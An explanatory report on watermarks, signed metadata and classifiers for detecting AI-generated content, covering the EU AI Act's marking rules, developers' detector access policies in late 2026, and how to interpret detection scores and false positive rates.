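# Private and public detection of AI-generated content: who can check where an output came from, and what that means for oversight

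## What provenance detection is and who can run it

Provenance detection means checking whether a text, image or recording came from a particular AI system, or from AI at all. Most of it relies on marks, which are machine-readable signs of origin that AI developers build into their models' output or attach to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to mark generated content and make it detectable. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rule by that date. But developers do not let everybody read their marks, so some people cannot use them to check where content came from.

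Suppose a newsroom receives a press release about a chemical spill, with a photograph of the plant on fire, and an editor suspects that both came from ChatGPT. The editor can test the photograph in a minute on a public OpenAI web page, which checks whether an uploaded image, audio file or PDF carries one of the company's marks. The editor can't run a similar test on the press release. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a hidden pattern for text that ChatGPT writes for users in the EU, but only researchers and expert organisations that the company has approved may use its detector, the software that looks for the pattern (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026).

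### Watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers

A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, in its word choices or pixel values. Embedding the pattern and detecting it both require the developer's cooperation, since only a matching detector can find it. But the watermark stays with the content wherever it goes, including through copy and paste.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which calls these notes Content Credentials. The developer records in the note that its system made or processed the file, then signs the note cryptographically. Any program that follows the standard can then check the signature without the developer's help. A screenshot does not keep the note, and changing the file format can remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer,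 more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both metadata and a watermark on images. The metadata can hold more detail, and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Milis, Sander and colleagues point out in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that C2PA does not apply to pasted text, which has no file to carry a note. The press release would therefore have to be checked with a watermark or a classifier.

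A classifier is a detector trained to recognise AI style, and it needs nothing from the model's developer. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives frequent use of the word "quietly" as an example of what a classifier can pick up. A classifier can test output from any model, including models whose developers don't mark their output. The designer of a watermark can calculate how often unmarked text would match the pattern by chance, but a classifier's error rates come only from trials on particular collections of text or images, as *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) explains. Those rates may not hold for a new model or an unusual writer. OpenAI withdrew its own early text classifier because it was too inaccurate.

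A developer could also keep a copy of everything its model produces, instead of marking it, and search the copies on request. Zhao and colleagues object that this would take a lot of storage and could expose private conversations. This method would also miss anything people generate with models they run on their own machines.

### How a key fixes the choice of words

Text watermarks hide a pattern in the random choices a language model makes as it writes. A model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick among the likely ones. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to be "sugary", and chance determines which of the two likely words appears.

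The watermark replaces the random choice with a calculation. The developer holds a secret key, and at each step a formula combines that key with the last few words to give every candidate word a number. In the version that Milis and colleagues describe, the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and look random to anyone without the key. The model favours candidates with high numbers but also takes each word's own probability into account, so "sugary" still has almost no chance. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and after "was cold and" the formula gives "overcast" 0.81 and "grey" 0.34. The model then writes "overcast". After a different phrase, "grey" may get the higher number, so the text shows no consistent preference for either word.

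Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic bases its own watermark on it. The method draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, gives each a number derived from the key, and runs a tournament in which the candidate with the higher number tends to advance.

To check a passage, the detector runs the same formula over its words. The resulting numbers scatter evenly if a person wrote the passage and run high if the watermarked model did. Over a few hundred words, a statistical test can show that high numbers are unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the digits of pi replace the dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves could work out afterwards that the moves came from pi.

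This works only when the model has more than one suitable next word to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable word is "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. Much computer code is similarly predictable. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, detection on code was little better than guessing.

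### Detecting a mark and creating one

Anyone who can compute those numbers can check whether a text follows them, and can also produce text that follows them without using the developer's model. Detection and forgery are separate abilities, but the usual text watermark makes both possible because the generator and the detector share a single secret key. If a developer gave the newsroom its key so that editors could test press releases, the editors could also write a statement of their own that tested as the developer's output. Zhao and colleagues define watermarking so that one key can create a watermark and another can detect it, but note that in many schemes the two keys are identical.

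*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between keeping a watermark's key secret and publishing it. While the key is secret, a university or court has to ask the developer to check a document and trust the answer, which may mean sending the developer confidential text. Publishing the key avoids this, but may help people imitate or evade the watermark.

Signed metadata avoids the problem because a digital signature uses two different keys. The developer signs with a private key and can safely publish the matching public key, which confirms signatures but cannot create them. Anthropic can therefore offer everyone a free checker for files that carry its credentials, while restricting its text detector to approved organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes this arrangement.

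Signing text in the same way, by embedding a signature in the words, is fragile because a single wrong symbol invalidates the signature, and people trim, correct and excerpt text all the time. An ordinary watermark tolerates some editing because it adds up many weak signals and can still be detected if a few are lost. Several research groups are trying to combine that tolerance with a public key, but Milis and colleagues write that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable all at once.

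A developer can still let others detect a watermark without letting them embed one, by keeping the secret and checking content for them on request. *SynthID-Image* (2025), on the image version of SynthID, treats the embedder and the detector as components that can be deployed separately, so a company can embed watermarks internally and open detection to trusted partners or end users. The editor who uploads the photograph of the fire receives the detector's result but no part of the detector.

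### The range of access

Under private detection, only the developer can run the detector. Under vetted access, approved outsiders can also ask for checks. More open arrangements are all forms of public detection, where anyone can check, although what people receive varies a good deal.

| Arrangement | What an outsider gets | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Whatever results the developer chooses to share | Everything |
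| Vetted access | Answers to queries, after approval | That the detector works as described and that access will continue |
| Public yes-or-no queries | Answers to queries, without approval | The same, plus the handling of whatever people submit |
| Released software | A detector to run on one's own machine | That it matches the marks now in use |
| Public key | A check that anyone can run, without the power to create the mark | That the developer guards its private key |

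By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen to limit text detection to vetted organisations. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes media and fact-checkers, so the newsroom could at least apply.

A detection service may answer a query with only a yes or no, a score for the whole passage, or a score for every word. More detailed answers are more useful both to honest testers and to people who want to tamper with the mark, so Milis and colleagues study these levels separately.

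Google has published code for SynthID-Text, and anyone can run it with their own key on their own model. But they can't use it to find the watermark in text from Gemini, Google's chatbot, because the release doesn't include the key that Gemini uses. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues had to experiment on other models because no public tool could test the deployed systems.

The arrangement in the last row of the table is the most demanding. Fairoze et al. aim for a watermark that anyone can detect but only the model's provider can embed. They present this as an answer to the privacy problem and the conflict of interest that arise when only the provider can check. Fu and colleagues use the term "public verifiability" only for arrangements that control who can create valid marks. Letting everyone run the test is a weaker property, because if the test also reveals how to forge a mark,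 the mark soon stops proving where a text came from.

### What a positive or negative result means

Suppose the newsroom gets access to Anthropic's detector and the press release tests positive. The editor has learned that Claude, Anthropic's model, probably processed the text at some point, but can't tell from the watermark whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team that drafts a release itself and uses Claude to clean it up or translate it may put an AI signature on the result. Translation is the clearest case, since the model chooses every word while the facts and the argument come from somebody else. Light proofreading leaves so few of the model's words in the text that the detector may find nothing.

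A positive result doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text as it now stands. Someone may have changed it after Claude returned it, and a watermark that survives editing will survive malicious editing too. Detectors also sometimes flag unmarked text by chance, and watermarks can be forged. Nor can a positive result show whether there was a chemical spill, because a firm reporting a real accident may well have asked a chatbot to draft the announcement.

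The editor can conclude much less from a negative result, which does not show that a human wrote the release. The text may be too short, or somebody may have reworded it. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, its detector missed about one in five passages of roughly 150 words. The text may also come from a model that predates marking or never had it. OpenAI's image checker therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

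The result also depends on whose detector the editor used. Anthropic's key finds only Anthropic's watermark, so a release from ChatGPT would test negative however thoroughly OpenAI had marked it. *ByteMark* (2026) notes that each text watermark test it evaluates requires assuming a source, because the test depends on how that source's system processes text, and the passage does not reveal which system produced it. Srinivasan (2024) had already pointed out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that someone who wants to rule out every AI mark has to try one developer's detector after another, and may still not know after the last negative whether the right detector was among them.

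### Oversight without the developer's word

Oversight here means that outsiders can trace content and test a developer's claims about its marks without relying on its word. Access to a detector only partly helps them trace content. Srinivasan observed that when the developer runs the service, nobody else can independently confirm that the watermark is there. A study by the European Commission (2026) uses a broader criterion, accessibility, which covers how easily the people concerned can verify a marking technique and interpret its results correctly.

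What outsiders can verify depends on the claim. Nemecek and colleagues sorted Anthropic's and Google's assurances, and their users' complaints, by what it would take to settle each one. Anthropic said that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Anyone can check this by inspecting the text and reading the token count, and the check confirmed it.

The claim that watermarking does not harm quality is harder to settle. Researchers found that the public version of SynthID-Text altered prose no more than a change of random seed would. This is good evidence about the published method, but only indirect evidence about Claude, whose settings are secret. To test Claude itself, they would need matched outputs with and without the watermark, which no developer had released. To test how well the watermark survives editing, they would want a detector that returns a score, but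 scores also help people who tamper with the watermark.

Anthropic says that its watermark cannot identify a user, but no outside experiment can test this claim. A developer could give each customer a different key and tell customers apart by checking which key fits a text, and the text would look no different. Nemecek and colleagues have no reason to think that Anthropic does this, but they argue that neither the company nor its critics can prove it either way. Settling the question would take an independent audit of how the company assigns its keys, which public access to the detector would not provide.

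## Finding out who may check which outputs

The law partly determines whether the newsroom can check the press release. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires every provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make sure it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

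The article does not specify who must be able to detect AI-generated content. On a narrow reading, a developer could comply with a detector that only it can use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted, rules this out for its signatories, who commit to providing a detector to their own users, people who come across the content, and other legitimate parties such as authorities, independent researchers, civil society and the media.

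### Dates and legal status

The duties in Article 50(2) have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duties now cover old and new systems.

The Code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it, consulting more than 187 participants in three rounds. According to the European Commission, the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. A company that signs gets a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the authorities will concentrate on whether it follows the Code. But signing is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50(2), but it has not committed to the access terms described below.

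In the Code, "will" introduces measures that signatories must meet, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the rules, as have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

### Which outputs must carry a mark

Access to a detector is useful only if the content carries a mark. Signatories to the Code must normally mark images, audio, video and containerised text with both signed metadata and a watermark. Containerised text is the Code's term for text inside a structured file, such as a PDF, a Word document or a web page.

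Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Very short text needs no mark. Text above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, must carry a watermark, even though detection near that length is less reliable than on very long passages.

The newsroom's options therefore depend on how the press release arrives. If an AI system produced it as a PDF, the file should contain signed metadata that anyone can read with standard software. If somebody pasted the same words into an email, only the watermark would be left, and the Code lets developers withhold text watermark detectors from the public.

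Signatories may add other methods but may not rely on them alone. They can log their outputs or keep fingerprints, which are compact, searchable descriptions of past outputs. They can also offer a classifier to detect content that has lost its marks. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider classifiers mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so a company that offers one may limit access to experts.

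### Public access and its exceptions

The Code makes public detection the default. If the general public may see the content, signatories must make the detector available to them through a suitable interface. Signatories can do this by running an online service, distributing software, or publishing a specification that lets anyone build a detector. Any one of these is enough, so a company can comply by offering only an online service, without letting outsiders run its watermark detector on their own machines.

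A company may offer the detector only to the people who will see the output if their number is limited, as with some systems for professional use, and if effective safeguards stop the content from spreading further.

The exception for free-form text affects far more people. A signatory may restrict access to its text watermark detector to the extent that the detector is less reliable and robust and may give misleading or low-confidence results. It must still grant access to verified experts with a legitimate need. The Code lists them:

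- market surveillance authorities, which are the national bodies that enforce the Act
- other regulators and law enforcement authorities
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations with official status for reporting illegal content to online platforms
- independent researchers, and educational and research organisations
- civil society organisations

The newsroom clearly belongs on this list, but private individuals do not, which can put them at a disadvantage. A university that suspects a student used Claude to write an essay can apply to run Anthropic's detector, but the student can't apply to run it in their own defence.

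The restriction may last only until more reliable and robust detection for free-form text has emerged and become the state of the art. The Code sets no date or error rate for deciding when this has happened, so a company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about whether it has. Under the Code, robustness includes resistance to deliberate tampering as well as to ordinary editing, so a company could argue that text detection must stay restricted for as long as people can remove the watermark.

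### Fees, limits and confidentiality

Detection must be free, with one exception. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users and a detector that is expensive to run may charge a reasonable fee when a single user sends an unusually large number of requests.

The experts listed above never pay, and signatories may not limit how many requests these experts send. A researcher who wants to check 100,000 news articles for a developer's watermark should therefore be able to do so for free. Elsewhere the Code encourages companies to limit the rate of requests, because an attacker could use repeated queries to work out how to defeat a mark. Companies can't apply such a limit to verified experts, so they have to rely more on vetting experts carefully before approving them.

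The Code also addresses the worry that people must hand over confidential documents to have them checked. Signatories may use what people submit only to look for marks, with limited exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period for security, but not a verbatim copy of the content. The Code encourages them to ask, where they can, for only a derived version of the content that does not reveal its meaning.

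The person who ran the check can download a signed copy of the result. It includes the time, an identifier for the detector, and a hash, a short code computed from the submitted content that changes if the content changes. If the chemical company later disputed the newsroom's story, the editor could use this copy to show what the detector had reported about that exact text.

### When a company retires a detector

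A company may replace its detector only if the new one performs at least as well and still recognises content the company marked earlier. Without this rule, a company could switch to a new watermark and leave several years of output untraceable.

A company that closes down may have no replacement to offer. If it developed its own detector, the Code requires it to make that detector available to the market surveillance authorities, subject to confidentiality and security safeguards, so that they can still check old content. This requirement does not extend to journalists or researchers, who would lose direct access and have to ask an authority for help. Nor does it cover a start-up that relied on another firm's detection service. In that case, the newsroom would depend on the other firm to keep the service running.

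### Interoperability by February 2027

Signed metadata is already interoperable, and since 2 August 2026 signatories have had to follow established standards for it. Watermarks have no such common standard. For now, signatories must publish information on how to reach their detectors and build them into other tools. By 2 February 2027 each signatory must also adopt at least one of four solutions:

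- **A common access method.** Detectors accept queries and return results in a standard form, so a single tool can pass content to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers.
- **A signpost.** The content carries a publicly readable sign that indicates which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A consortium of signatories offers one detector that recognises the output of all its members. Any other signatory can join, including small companies.
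- **An equivalent.** The company uses some other method that makes detectors work together comparably well.

A common access method would let the editor submit the press release once, but the tool might then have to send the confidential document to several companies, even though only one of them could have generated it. A signpost avoids this by identifying the right detector in advance.

For text, however, a signpost would also reveal much of what the restricted detector is meant to find. A reader who finds a signpost to Anthropic's detector has good reason to suspect that Claude processed the text, even without Anthropic's approval to use the detector. The Code requires safeguards against misuse, and the solution must not weaken a company's other watermarks.

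After the February deadline, the newsroom may still have to check outputs in more than one place, because different companies may choose different solutions. The interoperability terms also leave the restriction on text detectors in place, so the editor may still need each company's approval. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the four solutions as a minimum, and signatories also commit to adopting common standards as they emerge.

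### Who can check what in December 2026

Like the Code, the developers' current policies treat text differently from other content. The public can check many images and recordings, but OpenAI and Anthropic let only organisations they approve use their text detectors.

| Developer and content | Mark | Who can check | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | Signed metadata and SynthID watermark | Anyone | OpenAI's verification page or programming interface; Google's portal for the watermark |
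| OpenAI, audio | SynthID watermark | Anyone | The same |
| OpenAI, text | Watermark for eligible users in the EU, and for API customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Application, decided case by case |
| Anthropic, supported files | Signed metadata | Anyone | Claude Content Checker |
| Anthropic, text | Watermark, worldwide, on supported models | Eligible organisations and selected business customers | Private preview, by request |
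| Google, images, video and audio | SynthID watermark | Anyone with a suitable account | SynthID Detector portal; Google also offers checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome |
| Google, text | SynthID watermark | Not covered by the public portal | No public route in the portal |
| Meta, images | Signed metadata | Anyone, for the metadata | Standard software; Meta also runs a checker for its Muse Image models |

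### Checking images, audio and video

OpenAI opened its verification page for images on 19 May 2026. The page checks only for OpenAI's marks. On 31 July, OpenAI added audio and a programming interface, so a newsroom can build the check into its own software instead of uploading files by hand. OpenAI says organisations that need to check large numbers of files can apply for higher limits.

Google has moved from vetted access to public detection. In May 2025, it gave an early version of its SynthID Detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site for everyone. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), the site finds SynthID watermarks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean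 company Kakao, and Google says support for Apple is coming soon.

Google's portal covers more companies than OpenAI's page, but it checks only for the watermark. If heavy editing has destroyed the watermark in a ChatGPT image but left the metadata intact, the portal will find nothing, whereas OpenAI's page can still find the metadata. OpenAI's page is therefore the better place to start for an editor who suspects that an image came from ChatGPT, and Google's portal is better for one with no particular source in mind.

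Google's portal recognises four companies' marks, so it already resembles the shared detector that the Code describes. But it covers only companies that have adopted Google's watermark, while the Code's detector belongs to a consortium that any signatory can join, even one with its own marking method.

Members of the public must sign in to Google's SynthID Detector with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms set daily limits and forbid bulk checking by software. An editor could still check a single photograph, but a researcher could not use the portal to measure how many of the images on a social network came from AI. The Code promises independent researchers unlimited checks, so Google, as a signatory, would need to give them another way to run those checks.

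Google deletes each upload once it has returned the result, but keeps what it calls a media signature, a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. The Code forbids keeping a verbatim copy but allows minimal data for security, such as traffic logs. Because the fingerprint is derived from the file's content, it is less clearly allowed than a traffic log, though it is not a verbatim copy. A journalist with a sensitive file may want to know this before uploading it.

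Many people will never visit the portal, because Google has built the same checks into products they already use. Search, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser together handle more than a million verification requests a day. Google also says it has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023.

Meta runs its own checker for images from its Muse Image models. Reuters found in July that the tool missed cropped images, according to Constantin. Meta also attaches C2PA metadata, which anyone can read (InfoQ, 2026).

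### Checking text

OpenAI announced its EU text watermark on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It planned to roll out the watermark to eligible users in the following weeks, including in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI chose not to make the watermark a global default at launch.

Oddly, this decision makes the watermark depend on the writer's location rather than the reader's. If a public relations firm in Chicago drafts the chemical company's statement in ChatGPT and sends it to a newsroom in Hamburg, the text will normally have no watermark. The newsroom could gain access to OpenAI's detector, run it correctly and still not learn whether the text came from ChatGPT. If a firm in Lyon drafts the same statement, the detector might recognise it.

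It is harder to predict whether text from other companies' products will be watermarked. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its API, or programming interface, can turn the watermark on for certain models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that OpenAI describes this as letting customers decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations. Article 50(2) places such obligations on whoever provides the finished system, which may be a company that sells a writing assistant in the EU.

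Researchers and expert organisations have been able to apply for access to OpenAI's text detector since the day it was announced, and OpenAI decides each application separately. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, which matches the reason the Code allows. "Expert organisations" is vaguer than the Code's list, so a newsroom can't tell whether it qualifies, but the Code supports its application.

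Anthropic marks far more of its text. Its watermark applies worldwide, in all its own products and in Claude accessed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The statement from Chicago would carry a watermark if the firm had used a supported Claude model. The editor would need Anthropic's detector even if the firm had bought access to Claude from Microsoft, because the watermark comes from the model rather than the cloud provider.

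By early December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many models it released before August 2026. Six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not carry it reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and organisations request access through a form. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations closely follow the Code's list, but narrow civil society organisations to EU groups. A group in Nairobi may therefore encounter Claude's watermarked text without being an obvious candidate to check it. Anthropic also gives access to selected businesses that must verify the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act, and plans to widen access over time.

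Google has built its text watermark into Gemini, but its public portal accepts only images, video and audio. A newsroom that wanted to check whether Gemini wrote a press release would have to ask Google for the expert access promised in the Code.

More text watermarks are coming. On 2 December 2026, the day the transition period for older systems ended, the French developer Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes a watermark and its detector. Detecting the watermark requires a secret key, as with the other companies' text watermarks.

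## Reading a detection result

A text detector gives a passage a score and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold. To judge how likely that report is to be correct, an editor needs to know how often the detector flags text without a watermark, how often it flags text with one, and how common watermarked text is among the passages it checks.

### How a detector scores a passage

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The key gives each candidate word a number, r. Milis and colleagues explain that the model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to that word. When two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher r, so it chose "overcast" (0.81) over "grey" (0.34).

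The detector recomputes r for each word in the passage and adds up −log(1 − r), using natural logarithms. It does not need the probabilities. "Overcast" adds 1.66 to the score, whereas "grey" would have added 0.42. A word with an r of 0.99 adds 4.6.

In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −log(1 − r) averages 1. Over n tokens, the sum follows a Gamma(n, 1) distribution, which has an average of n and a standard deviation of √n. An unmarked passage of 400 tokens therefore scores about 400, give or take 20.

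According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), OpenAI's technical report proposes the same sum for detecting textGrain, the company's text watermark. Detectors for SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, average their numbers instead. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that each number behaves like a coin toss in human writing, so the average stays near one half and tends to be closer to it in longer passages.

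These calculations assume that each value is drawn independently. When a phrase repeats, the key and the preceding words are the same, so r is the same too, and a detector that counts every repeat counts one coincidence twice. *ByteMark* measured the effect on human-written text, using a threshold that should have flagged 2.28% of passages. When the detector counted every repeat, it flagged 5.1% of the Chinese passages and 4.0% of the German ones. Counting each repeated combination only once avoids the problem.

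### Choosing a threshold

If a developer accepts a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold from the Gamma distribution is about 465 for a 400-token passage and about 890 for an 800-token passage.

Marked text scores higher only where the model had a choice. Suppose the model has two equally likely words to choose from at 30% of tokens and only one at the rest. A token with one option adds 1 to the score on average, the same as in unmarked text, because the key can't change it. When there are two options, the model picks the word with the higher random value, which adds 1.5 on average. Marked text therefore averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15 per token.

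| Tokens | Average score, unmarked | Threshold | Average score, marked | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 247 | 230 | 13% |
| 400 | 400 | 465 | 460 | 41% |
| 800 | 800 | 890 | 920 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,726 | 1,840 | over 99% |

The detector catches about 4 in 10 marked passages at 400 tokens, where the average marked passage scores just below the threshold, and more than 8 in 10 at 800 tokens. Doubling the length doubles what the watermark adds to the score, from 60 points to 120. But chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so the threshold rises from 65 points above the unmarked average to 90.

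The developer could catch more marked passages by lowering the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold for 400 tokens drops to about 448 and the detector catches about 7 in 10 marked passages, but it also flags ten times as many unmarked ones. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

Most published figures use a false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that, at that rate, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token psychology passages. Nemecek and colleagues, using the public version of SynthID-Text, detected 56% to 59% of passages of the same length and 39% of 200-token passages. The two tests used different models and texts, so they don't show which watermark is better. Both used unedited text, and editing lowers detection rates.

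### Short, factual and code passages

In the worked example, a detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would catch only about one in eight passages of 200 tokens, the length above which the EU Code requires a watermark.

Factual text is even harder to detect because it offers fewer choices of words. If only 10% of tokens offered two equally likely words, marked passages of 800 tokens would have an average score of 840, well below the threshold of 890, and the detector would catch about 4 in 100. A passage with this few choices would need to be about 3,600 tokens long to have roughly the same chance of being caught as the 400-token passage in the table, which has three times as many choices per token but is one-ninth the length.

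Code tends to be predictable and short. When Nemecek and colleagues had two models solve programming problems, between 25% and 31% of the answers were exactly the same with and without the watermark. Fewer than 1% of one model's answers reached 200 tokens.

A better detector would not help with the identical answers. If a person and a model would both write exactly the same text, any detector will either wrongly flag the person's text or miss the model's. Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang (2026) make this argument in *Watermarking for Generative Models* and conclude that a developer should watermark only where the model has enough freedom in what it writes. Anthropic says it follows this practice.

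A developer could make short passages detectable by restricting the model's word choices more tightly. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a case in which every word must come from a list determined by the key. Sixteen tokens are then enough to detect the watermark, with a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. But the model could not use a word outside the list even when it was the only right answer.

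Under Gumbel-max, the key fully determines each word choice, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. OpenAI's textGrain instead leaves part of each choice to chance, which keeps answers varied but can weaken the link between the words and the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that some predictable, heavily diluted texts are detectable under Gumbel-max but not under textGrain, even with the best possible test. They attribute this to textGrain's design, because they can construct another watermark that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not.

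The proof concerns what happens as texts become very long, so it doesn't predict a detection rate for a press release. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for those comparisons.

A classifier may be a better tool than a watermark for short texts. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarking methods with two classifiers on output from Qwen models, and the classifiers did better on short passages. An editor who used a classifier could judge its error rates only from trial results.

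### How much a flag proves

Suppose a detector catches 60% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked ones. Somebody runs it on 100,000 texts.

| | 5% of texts marked | 0.1% of texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 3,000 | 60 |
| False flags | 95 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 38% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the second has so few marked texts that false flags outnumber correct ones. If the false positive rate were 1% instead, the second column would have about 1,000 false flags, and only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

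The "1 in 1,000" figure is the chance that the detector flags a text written without Claude, not the chance that a flagged text was written without Claude. Anthropic writes that its key can answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" To work out that likelihood from the score, whoever runs the detector also has to estimate how likely Claude's involvement was before the test.

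For a single document, the calculation is simplest in odds. This detector is 600 times as likely to flag a marked text as an unmarked one (60% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a watermark by 600. If the editor thought the press release was 50% likely to carry the watermark, the odds after a flag are 600 to 1. If the release came from a pile in which one text in 1,000 is marked, the odds after a flag are only about 0.6 to 1, which is the 38% probability in the table.

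A negative result shifts the odds much less. If 5% of texts are marked, a text that tests negative still has about a 2% chance of carrying the watermark, because the detector missed 2,000 of the 5,000 marked texts. Researchers who count flags to estimate how much text is marked have to correct for both false positives and missed watermarks.

Repeating the test on the same text doesn't help rule out a false positive. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues define the false positive rate for a fixed text over a random choice of key. Once the developer has chosen its key, a text that falsely tests positive will do so every time. It is more useful to test a different passage from the same sender or look for evidence unrelated to the watermark.

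### Checking with many detectors

An editor who doesn't know which model to suspect may try every available detector. Suppose 20 developers each offer one with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability that an unmarked text passes all 20 is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so about 2% of unmarked texts get at least one false flag.

If 5% of 100,000 texts are marked, a false positive rate of about 2% instead of 0.1% produces about 1,900 false flags instead of 95. If the right detector still catches 60% of the marked texts, the share of flagged texts that are marked falls from 97% to about 61%.

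False positive rates also add up, on a smaller scale, when one developer runs two tests. Milis and colleagues propose a detector that checks for a watermark and then for tampering, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and they count the combined rate on unmarked text as 2 in 1,000.

Each of the 20 detectors would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 to bring the combined rate back to 1 in 1,000. In the worked example, the threshold for 400 tokens would then rise from 465 to about 483, and the detector would catch about 14% of marked passages instead of 40%.

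A tool built on the Code's common access method would have to allow for these extra false positives. If the detectors return scores, the tool can do this by applying a stricter threshold. If they return only a yes or no, based on thresholds their developers set, it can count the flags but can't make the thresholds stricter. A signpost avoids most of the problem because the editor runs only one test.

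### What each arrangement lets the user see

Someone who runs released software with a known key can see the whole calculation. The *Interactive watermark detector*, an open demonstration, shows the score, the number of tokens it counted and the p-value, which is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. The user then decides what counts as a detection, and may choose too loose a threshold. The page describes a p-value below 0.05 as typically significant, but a user who adopted that standard would flag one unmarked text in 20.

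Query services usually show much less. OpenAI's public service for files, like its text detector, returns only a yes or no. OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks* lists two possible results for the SynthID watermark, "detected" and "not_detected". Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing detectors compute a score internally but that the public interfaces reduce it to a verdict.

Reducing a score to a yes or no can discard a lot of information. In the worked example, 400-token passages that score 465 and 500 both get a yes. But a score of 465 is about 130 times as likely from marked text as from unmarked text, while a score of 500 is about 9,000 times as likely. In the pile where one text in 1,000 is marked, the first passage has about an 11% chance of carrying the watermark and the second about 90%.

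Google's released detector for SynthID-Text keeps a little more of this information by using two thresholds and reporting "uncertain" between them. A middle category also makes error rates depend on how people count it. When the research group Epoch AI tested classifiers on AI text that imitated particular authors, Pangram missed 10.1% of it, or 6.1% if a "Mixed" result counted as a detection.

Under private detection and vetted access, the developer sets the threshold. It can choose a high one to avoid false accusations, or a low one to show regulators a good detection rate, and an outsider who sees only verdicts can't easily tell which it chose. OpenAI's published detection rates assume a 1% false positive rate, but the live detector may use a different setting. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it calibrated its deployed detector. They also note that people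 can challenge a result only through the company that produced it.

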